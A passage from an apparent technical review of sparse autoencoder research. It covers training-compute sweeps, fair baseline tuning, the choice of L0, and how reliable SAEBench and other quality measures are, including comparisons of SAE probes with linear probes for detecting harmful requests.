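| B, one L0 wanted | 2 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| A, five L0 values wanted | 10 | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| B, five L0 values wanted | 10 | 0 | 5 | 26 |

For a single SAE, B uses a quarter of A's compute, although its runs are 30% longer. If the group wants five L0 values and A's five penalties happen to produce suitable ones, A uses less compute. Setting L0 directly therefore saves the most compute when the search would produce SAEs that would go unused. Most of the Gemma Scope sweep was useful anyway.

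If the runs share activations, only the SAEs' own compute grows with n.

### Published sweeps and totals

Gao and colleagues list the grids they searched for their baselines on GPT-2 small. The resampling period is how often training re-initialises dead latents.

| Design | Penalties | Learning rates | Other choices | Runs, at most | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 | 4 | 2 resampling periods | 40 | 51 billion |
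| Gated | 5 | 3 | None | 15 | 38 billion |
| ProLU | 6 | 3 | 2 gradient estimators | 36 | 38 billion |

The full ReLU grid would process about 2 trillion tokens. If the researchers kept only the best run at each penalty, they used 5 of the 40 SAEs, so each SAE they kept required the compute of eight runs. Much of the ProLU grid was not useful for comparisons at an L0 of 128, because one of the two gradient estimators always produced SAEs with an L0 below 25.

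In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs of width 16,384 on about 500 million tokens each. The SAEs covered five designs, six L0 targets and three language models. Training took about 114 hours on two A800 GPUs, or 228 GPU-hours if both ran throughout. On that assumption, each SAE took about 1.1 GPU-hours on Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 on Qwen2.5-3B and 4 on Gemma 2 9B.

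These times are so short that several SAEs almost certainly shared each batch of activations. By the FLOP counts used earlier, 30 separate runs on Gemma 2 2B would take about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, but two A800s can do only about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ in the 17 hours reported for that model, even at peak speed.

The 114 hours appear to cover only the 90 finished SAEs. The ReLU and Gated designs needed a range of penalties to span the L0 targets, and any trial runs to find that range would take additional hours.

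Kurochkin and colleagues report about 330 GPU-days for KronSAE, a more informative figure because it includes preliminary research. That is 7,920 GPU-hours, 35 times Wang and colleagues' total, on faster chips. The main KronSAE sweep covers several factor sizes, numbers of heads, widths, L0 values and layers on two language models. A full grid would have about 860 valid settings for KronSAE and 72 for TopK.

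Training the widest SAE at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B on 250 million tokens takes roughly 45 minutes on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Most of the other runs would take less time, so the whole grid would need around 30 GPU-days, under a tenth of the total. Slower code would raise that share, but much of the remaining GPU time probably went to longer runs, evaluation and experiments that the paper doesn't report.

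A sweep can also tune a setting that hardly matters. Mudide and colleagues trained 22 Switch SAEs to choose the load-balancing coefficient, testing 11 values at each of two expert counts. The error was not very sensitive to the coefficient, and the same value was best for both expert counts.

If only the chosen expert ran, training all 22 SAEs would take about as much arithmetic as training one dense TopK SAE of the same width. Adding one shared pass through GPT-2 small barely changes this comparison. But if each run needed its own pass, the sweep would take nearly nine times as much compute as training that TopK SAE once. Sharing activations therefore saves a larger fraction of a sweep's compute when the SAEs themselves take less compute to train.

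### Unequal tuning

A sweep also affects how good a method looks. If researchers search over many settings for their new method and run the baseline with defaults, part of the measured gain comes from the search. This happens even if all the settings are equally good, because results vary between runs. For normally distributed results, the best of four runs is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 40 is about 2.2 standard deviations above it.

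In their main comparison, Kurochkin and colleagues mostly plot the best KronSAE result for each factor size m, chosen from up to four head counts. TopK has no equivalent setting to select over. They used the same learning rate for both methods and also show the spread across configurations, so readers can see how much the selection matters.

The saving also depends on the number of heads. At a width of 65,536 with m = 4, KronSAE's encoder computes 28% to 50% as many projections as TopK's. A reader therefore has to check that the quality and the saving come from the same configuration, as they do in the paper's plot of explained variance against FLOPs.

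Another of their comparisons shows how much the choice of baseline run can matter:

| Design, width 65,536 | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gated, one run | 68 | 0.831 |
| Gated, another run | 63 | 0.813 |
| KronSAE with Gated, best configuration | 63 | 0.832 |

KronSAE explains about as much of the variance as one Gated run and almost two percentage points more than the other. The difference in L0 probably accounts for only about a third of the gap between the two Gated runs, judging by how explained variance rises with L0 in the TopK results. Kurochkin and colleagues report both runs and conclude that the designs are on par, which seems right.

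A baseline can also lack part of its usual training method. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, test a design that adjusts the L1 penalty for each latent and adds a penalty on squared strengths. On synthetic data with strongly overlapping features, about 41% of its latents were dead, compared with over 95% for TopK. But they trained every design without auxiliary losses, and AuxK is a standard part of TopK training. The experiment therefore tests whether the new penalty prevents dead latents unaided, but it provides little evidence about how the design compares with TopK as normally trained.

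A comparison that gives every design the same settings can still be unfair, because a learning rate may suit one design better than another. Karvonen et al. and Wang et al. both used a rate of 0.0003 throughout. Gao et al. tried no rate above 0.0001 for Gated SAEs, even though their batches were 64 times larger than those of Karvonen et al., and larger batches usually tolerate higher rates.

This might help explain why Gated matched TopK in the OpenAI experiments but did worse at low L0 in SAEBench. The language models, widths and training lengths also differed, so testing this would require a new sweep.

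No one seems to have retuned the baselines in a published SAE comparison and measured how much of the gain remained, probably because it would take too much compute. Trying four learning rates for each of the more than 200 SAEs in SAEBench would take over 800 runs. Some researchers do search this thoroughly on a smaller scale. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) swept both the learning rate and the sparsity coefficient for every setting, with 100 million training examples per run.

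### Carrying settings over from small runs

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU with a target L0 remove the search over sparsity penalties because they let researchers set L0 directly. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six L0 values in every combination of layer, width and design, and accepted that designs trained with a sparsity penalty might miss those values.

The learning rate is harder to remove from a sweep, but a scaling rule can replace most of the search. Mudide and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' rule, which scales the learning rate as 1/√M, where M is the number of latents. Going from 32,768 latents to 16 million multiplies M by 512, so the rule lowers the rate by a factor of about 23. If the true exponent were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the rule would set the rate too low by a factor of 1.9. That is about one step in a grid that doubles the rate each time, so the rule could still work well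 as a starting point.

Gao and colleagues warn that their individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried few learning rates. The best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two across layers and sites of GPT-2 small. They also kept a running average of the weights, which allowed slightly higher learning rates.

Language model developers have a more systematic method called maximal update parametrisation (μP). It sets each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to the network's width, so that the best base learning rate stays roughly the same as the network gets wider. Researchers can then search for the best rate on a small model and use it to calculate the rate for a large one, as *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes. In *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, Hayou (2025) proves that the best rate for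 networks without non-linearities converges to a non-zero constant as width grows. With the standard parametrisation, the best rate shifts substantially.

In the language model experiments of *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the best peak learning rate carried over between widths but fell as training got longer. The decline fitted a cube-root rule, under which a run eight times as long needs about half the rate. These results come from language models and simple networks, so they may not hold for SAEs, but the direction agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that training to convergence needs a lower rate than training for a fixed amount of compute.

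Rescaling the activations also helps settings carry over. Karvonen and colleagues multiply them by a constant that makes their mean squared length 1, then build the constant into the SAE's weights after training. Without this step, activations ten times as long would make the squared error 100 times as large but the L1 penalty only ten times as large, so λ would have to be ten times as large to keep the same balance. An L0 penalty doesn't depend on length, so its λ would have to be 100 times as large.

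*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searched extensively over learning rate, width and sparsity on a one-layer language model, then reused the learning rate for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. It tuned the sparsity separately for each larger model, aiming to explain about 90% of the variance.

### The right L0 is unknown

Researchers who can set L0 directly still need to choose its value. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct value and that most SAEs in use have an L0 below it. If they are right, researchers who use TopK have to search for k instead of λ.

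Their argument starts from a case with two features of equal strength. The first appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. The SAE can use only one latent at a time. A latent that represents the first feature exactly misses the second whenever both appear, so the average squared error is 0.4. A latent that mixes the features in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 has an average squared error of 0.154. Training therefore favours the mixed latent, which represents neither feature properly.

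The same thing happened in synthetic data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Picking the SAE with the lowest error at that L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Every latent in the trained SAE mixed features. At an L0 of 18, some latents also mixed features, but many were correct.

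Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs no labelled data, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary vectors. Mixing the same feature into many latents makes their vectors more alike, so the measure should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in the synthetic experiments. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs were also best at detecting known concepts around that L0.

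The measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values. There may be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

Using the measure also requires a sweep over L0. For their main language-model tests, the researchers trained three SAEs with different random seeds at each L0, using 500 million tokens per SAE. With three seeds each, eight L0 values would take 24 runs. A sweep on a narrow SAE can't directly replace one on a wide SAE, because the narrow SAE covers fewer features and should have a lower L0. In the synthetic data, the right L0 was 11 for an SAE with 50 latents and 7.6 for one with 25.

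Changing L0 during a run could reduce the compute needed to find the best value. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to the correct value of 11 learned the right features, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully recovered. A single run could therefore lower L0 gradually and stop at the best value, but the similarity measure changes only many steps after L0 does, so the run can easily overshoot.

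In the synthetic experiments, JumpReLU with an ordinary penalty had an unexpected advantage: a wide range of λ values led to an L0 close to the correct one. Training towards a fixed L0 target loses this advantage. It's unclear how well the advantage carries over to language models, but JumpReLU did detect concepts much better than BatchTopK at high L0.

A higher L0 would also reduce the savings from sparse kernels. With 200 active latents, the sparse decoder that Draye and colleagues timed would be slower than a dense one at every width they tested up to 65,536.

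### Divergence and runs cut short

Failed runs probably waste less compute than searches in most projects. If one run in five diverges, on average halfway through, and has to start again, there is one failure for every four successes, which wastes an eighth of a run per success. A search over five penalties wastes four whole runs if the researcher needs only one SAE.

A group training one of the largest SAEs may have enough compute for only one attempt. When Gao and colleagues scaled up on GPT-4, training became unstable at higher learning rates unless they limited the size of the gradients. The AuxK loss also very occasionally produced an invalid number, which could have ruined the run, so they replaced it with zero. Neither fix adds much computation, but discovering that it is needed can take a failed run.

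Some runs run out of compute before converging, and Gao and colleagues had to leave their 16-million-latent SAE out of their main series of converged SAEs because of this. The learning rate may also be too low for a run that stops early. Training to convergence needs a lower rate, so a researcher who plans for convergence and then stops early gets a worse SAE than the same compute could have produced.

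### What to report

A paper that claims a saving should list the settings tried for each method and the number of runs, including discarded ones. It should report total GPU-hours as well as FLOPs per step, and state how many of those hours went to producing activations and whether runs shared them. A single total like the one for KronSAE is useful, but it doesn't show how much tuning each method received.

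Baselines need the same tuning budget as the new method. If that takes too much compute, researchers can plot each method's best result so far against the number of runs, which shows whether the new method is ahead after five runs or only after 40.

The final comparison should also include several seeds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained four variants from three seeds each, which took 12 runs instead of 4. Repeating only the final configurations takes far fewer runs than repeating a whole sweep.

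Papers should report the compute used to develop a method separately from the compute needed to apply it to a new language model. Later users of Switch SAEs may be able to reuse the published coefficient without repeating the 22 runs, but they will probably still have to choose an L0.

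## Which measure of quality to hold fixed

Equal tuning makes a comparison fairer, but a method that uses less compute is a saving only if its SAEs are as good as the ones they replace. Most papers compare reconstruction error at a given L0. Gao and colleagues used this measure for much of their work and gave two warnings about it.

Reconstruction errors aren't comparable across dictionary widths. In a wider dictionary, the choice of which latents fire carries more information about the activation, so a low error is easier to reach. Choosing 32 latents out of 32,768 can convey about 362 bits, while choosing 32 out of 16 million can convey about 650. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results, widening the dictionary from 131,072 latents to 16 million, with 32 active, lowers the normalised error from about 0.42 to 0.30. The smaller dictionary would need about 256 active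 latents to match that.

The other warning is that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct every input perfectly without explaining any of them. Real SAEs are far from this limit, and for k = 32 the fitted curve levels off at an error of about 0.20 however wide the SAE gets. Wider SAEs also generally did better on the team's other measures, such as how well the best single latent detects a known concept. The lower error therefore usually came with better latents, but it doesn't measure how much better they were.

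The choice of quality measure matters most for methods that change the width. Switch SAEs do better than TopK SAEs when both use the same amount of arithmetic but worse when both have the same width, and reconstruction error can't be used to decide which comparison is the right one.

### Why loss recovered looks so high

An SAE can score high on loss recovered and still make the model much worse, as the GPT-4 SAE that scored 98.2% did. SAEs of quite different quality also get similar scores, because the baseline, zeroing the activation, is so harmful.

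Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally and 12.0 with the activation zeroed. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.18 recovers 98.2% of the difference, and one that raises it to 2.27 recovers 97.3%. The second SAE increases the loss by 50% more than the first but scores less than one percentage point lower, so a paper could easily describe the two as equally good.

*C²R* (2026), which adds a training loss to reduce feature splitting and absorption, reports full recovery for every design it tested except Matryoshka, so the score can't rank the other designs.

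KL divergence is more sensitive than average loss because it counts every shift in the model's predictions, including shifts that cancel out in the average. But benchmarks often report it as a share of the divergence caused by zeroing the activations, which again makes results look better than they are. Raw KL divergence and delta loss avoid this problem.

### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test whether better reconstruction leads to better features. They compared ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-annealing SAEs (P-annealing gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training). The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Each was trained on 500 million tokens of activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M.

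The table lists the eight evaluations, with running times on an RTX 3090 GPU for an SAE with 16,000 latents. The last column comes from David Chanin's audit of the benchmark, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

| Evaluation | What it tests | Minutes per SAE | Smallest reliable difference |
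|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Loss recovered and L0 | 9 | Not listed |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent and then predict where it fires | 9 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent detects a known concept | 3 | 0.035 |
| Absorption | Whether first-letter latents miss some of their tokens | 26 | Not audited |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact about Paris, such as its country, but not its language | 45 | 0.004 |
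| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing 10 latents removes a bias from a classifier | 6 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing 50 latents for one concept harms only the classifier for that concept | 2 | 0.083 |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and little else | 10 | Not audited |

### Where the rankings disagree

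At L0 below 100, the designs rank on loss recovered, from best to worst, as BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. But in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200, Matryoshka does best on five of the eight evaluations: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A researcher who looked only at loss recovered would therefore pass over Matryoshka. Similarly, P-annealing does worse than Gated on loss recovered but consistently beats it on absorption.

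The measures also rank widths differently. Karvonen and colleagues trained every width on the same number of tokens, so an SAE with 65,000 latents took about 16 times as much SAE compute as one with 4,000. Loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved with width. Absorption and SCR got worse for most designs, so by those two measures the narrow SAE is often better despite using less compute.

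The same goes for training length. TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents reached most of their final scores on many of the measures after 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full run. Stopping there would cut training tenfold, but most individual features may still change after that point, as the *Diminishing Returns* experiments showed. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that small numerical gains may correspond to large qualitative ones.

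Some of these results depend on the language model. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR doesn't appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions less clearly.

### How much of a ranking is noise

Matryoshka's wins on SCR and TPP, two of its five, now look doubtful. Chanin found that scores on both tests fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On synthetic data with known features, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary on SCR at its standard setting. He recommends dropping both tests. His audit doesn't cover absorption, where Matryoshka's lead is large.

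In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka SAEs, only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished them. Four of the seven measure reconstruction. The others are RAVEL's combined score and two settings of sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. No other metric separated SAEs as clearly as squared error.

This makes it hard to show that a cheaper method has preserved quality. If the method lowers single-latent probing accuracy by 0.02, one run of the original test will probably miss the loss, because the smallest difference it can reliably detect is 0.035. A result of "no significant difference" on such a noisy test is therefore weak evidence that quality was preserved. sae-probes can reliably detect a difference as small as 0.004.

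This precision is the best argument for keeping reconstruction error at a fixed L0 as the common measure. The measure requires no labels or judge model, and everyone computes it in roughly the same way. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient", which seems about right.

### The same error with different features

Even a precise measure of explained variance can fail to show how many of the true features an autoencoder has recovered. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs with the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance. However, TopK recovered 43% of the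 true features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

The features in this test fire independently, unlike those in a language model, so I wouldn't expect the percentages to carry over.

 But four SAEs that look identical by explained variance can clearly differ fivefold in the features they find.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested the other measures on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B by freezing parts of an SAE at random values. One version freezes the dictionary vectors, another freezes the encoder, and a "soft-frozen" version keeps each dictionary vector at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If a measure detects real learning, a fully trained SAE should score much better on it than these versions.

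In the headline figures, the baselines scored close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The paper presents this as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs rather than as a verdict against SAEs.

The soft-frozen SAE is less random than its name suggests, though. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, so it has plenty of room to learn. The fully frozen versions did much worse on some measures. At L0 = 160, a JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance when fully trained, 79% when soft-frozen, and about 60% with either the encoder or the decoder frozen. Explained variance therefore distinguished trained SAEs from those with random parts better than sparse probing did, where a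 BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder matched the trained one at 0.70.

Sparse probing scores also have a narrower useful range than it seems. Random guessing scores 0.50, but Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 using single entries of the raw activation vector at the same layer of Gemma. A trained SAE that scores 0.70 is only 0.05 above that.

### Interpretable latents and useful ones

Researchers often assume that an SAE with more interpretable latents will also be more useful. Wang and colleagues tested this by using their 90 SAEs for steering, which means adding a latent's dictionary vector to the activations to push the language model towards a concept. A judge model rated whether the resulting text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

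They compared the ranking of SAEs by interpretability with the ranking by steering, using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. Tau-b was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, the two rankings agree on about 65% of pairs of SAEs, compared with 50% by chance.

The link was strongest in sparse SAEs. The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at 160 and 320, and slightly negative above 500. Each group has just 15 SAEs, and only the correlation at 50 is clearly different from chance.

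Many latents have little effect on the model's output, even when their meaning is clear. Wang and colleagues therefore picked latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by about 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the latents chosen this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering was roughly zero, so measuring steering directly is a better way to judge an SAE meant for steering.

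Average interpretability scores can also mislead because they give a latent that fires constantly the same weight as one that hardly ever fires. In a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent by how often it fires. When they penalized very frequent latents in JumpReLU SAEs, reconstruction got slightly worse at a given L0, but interpretability by the weighted score stayed the same or improved.

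### Do autoencoders beat simple probes?

That update is mainly about a more basic doubt. The DeepMind team wanted to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks. They compared SAE latents with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and learns the weights from labelled examples. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on new datasets and new jailbreaks.

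The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap between the two probes.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These performed worse than a probe on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 on new ones. The SAE had discarded important information, and a test on familiar prompts alone would barely have shown it.

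Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which covers many more datasets. On average, probes on SAE latents did worse than logistic regression when data was scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. Adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the two lead researchers say they repeatedly found SAEs promising until they compared them with a strong enough baseline. They argue that progress should mean measurable improvement on a useful real-world task.

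One good reply is that a linear probe needs labels, so it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. The DeepMind team's SAE unexpectedly revealed that only the harmless prompts in an early dataset contained questions. The team fixed the dataset before comparing the methods, which helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws with simpler methods. Another reply is that, according to Smith and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse of biology.

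Smith and colleagues responded by giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority, while keeping SAEs as a tool. They suggest that future work should put much less effort into improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They also ask for SAEs of acceptable quality that take much less compute to train, since a researcher who only wants a practical tool may gladly accept worse reconstruction.

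### The cost of evaluation

Task measures take much longer to compute than reconstruction error. The SAEBench timings add up to 110 minutes per SAE, plus 152 minutes of set-up that later SAEs can share. At that rate, evaluating 200 SAEs takes about 370 GPU-hours.

Evaluation takes about as long as a short training run. The 200-million-token runs that cost about a dollar for six SAEs would take roughly 107 minutes per SAE on an RTX 3090 at 40% of its peak speed. Halving that training time would therefore cut the combined training and evaluation time by only about a quarter.

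Using a judge model adds to the cost of evaluation. SAEBench uses GPT-4o mini to describe 1,000 latents per SAE and then to predict which of 14 short passages activate each one. At 128 tokens per passage, the predictions alone take about 1.8 million input tokens. Scoring every latent in a 16-million-latent SAE this way would take almost 30 billion, about three-quarters as many tokens as Gao and colleagues used to train theirs. Researchers therefore score only a sample of latents, but a sample of 1,000 covers about 6% of a 16,000-latent SAE and less than 0.01% of a 16-million-latent one.

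Steering tests also need generated text. Wang and colleagues used 100 concepts, ten instructions and six steering strengths, so the judge had to rate up to 6,000 answers per SAE.

Each frozen baseline needs its own training run. Korznikov and colleagues report about 12 hours on an A100 for each SAE, so training one design and all three baselines takes 48 hours instead of 12. A group can run this check once per design rather than for every SAE.

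### Matching the measure to the purpose

For a faster implementation of the same SAE, such as one that uses sparse kernels, reconstruction error is enough, because the latents should be the same apart from rounding. For a new design at the same width and L0, reconstruction error and delta loss are a good first filter. The absorption test and sae-probes can then show whether the design is worse in ways that the reconstruction metrics don't measure.

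Equal error doesn't mean equal quality when SAEs differ in width, so it makes more sense to fix the total compute and compare them on their intended task. Someone tracing how a language model reaches an answer needs reconstructions that preserve its behaviour, so raw KL divergence or delta loss matters most. Someone building a monitor should start with a linear probe and test both the probe and the SAE on unfamiliar data. If the probe does better and labels are available, skipping the SAE takes the least compute.

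Searching for rare or unexpected concepts is the hardest use to evaluate. Explained variance hardly changes when a rare feature is missing, and labelled tests cover only concepts that somebody has already thought of. The most relevant check is to count how many latents match those of a much longer run, as *Diminishing Returns* does, but that requires doing the long run at least once.
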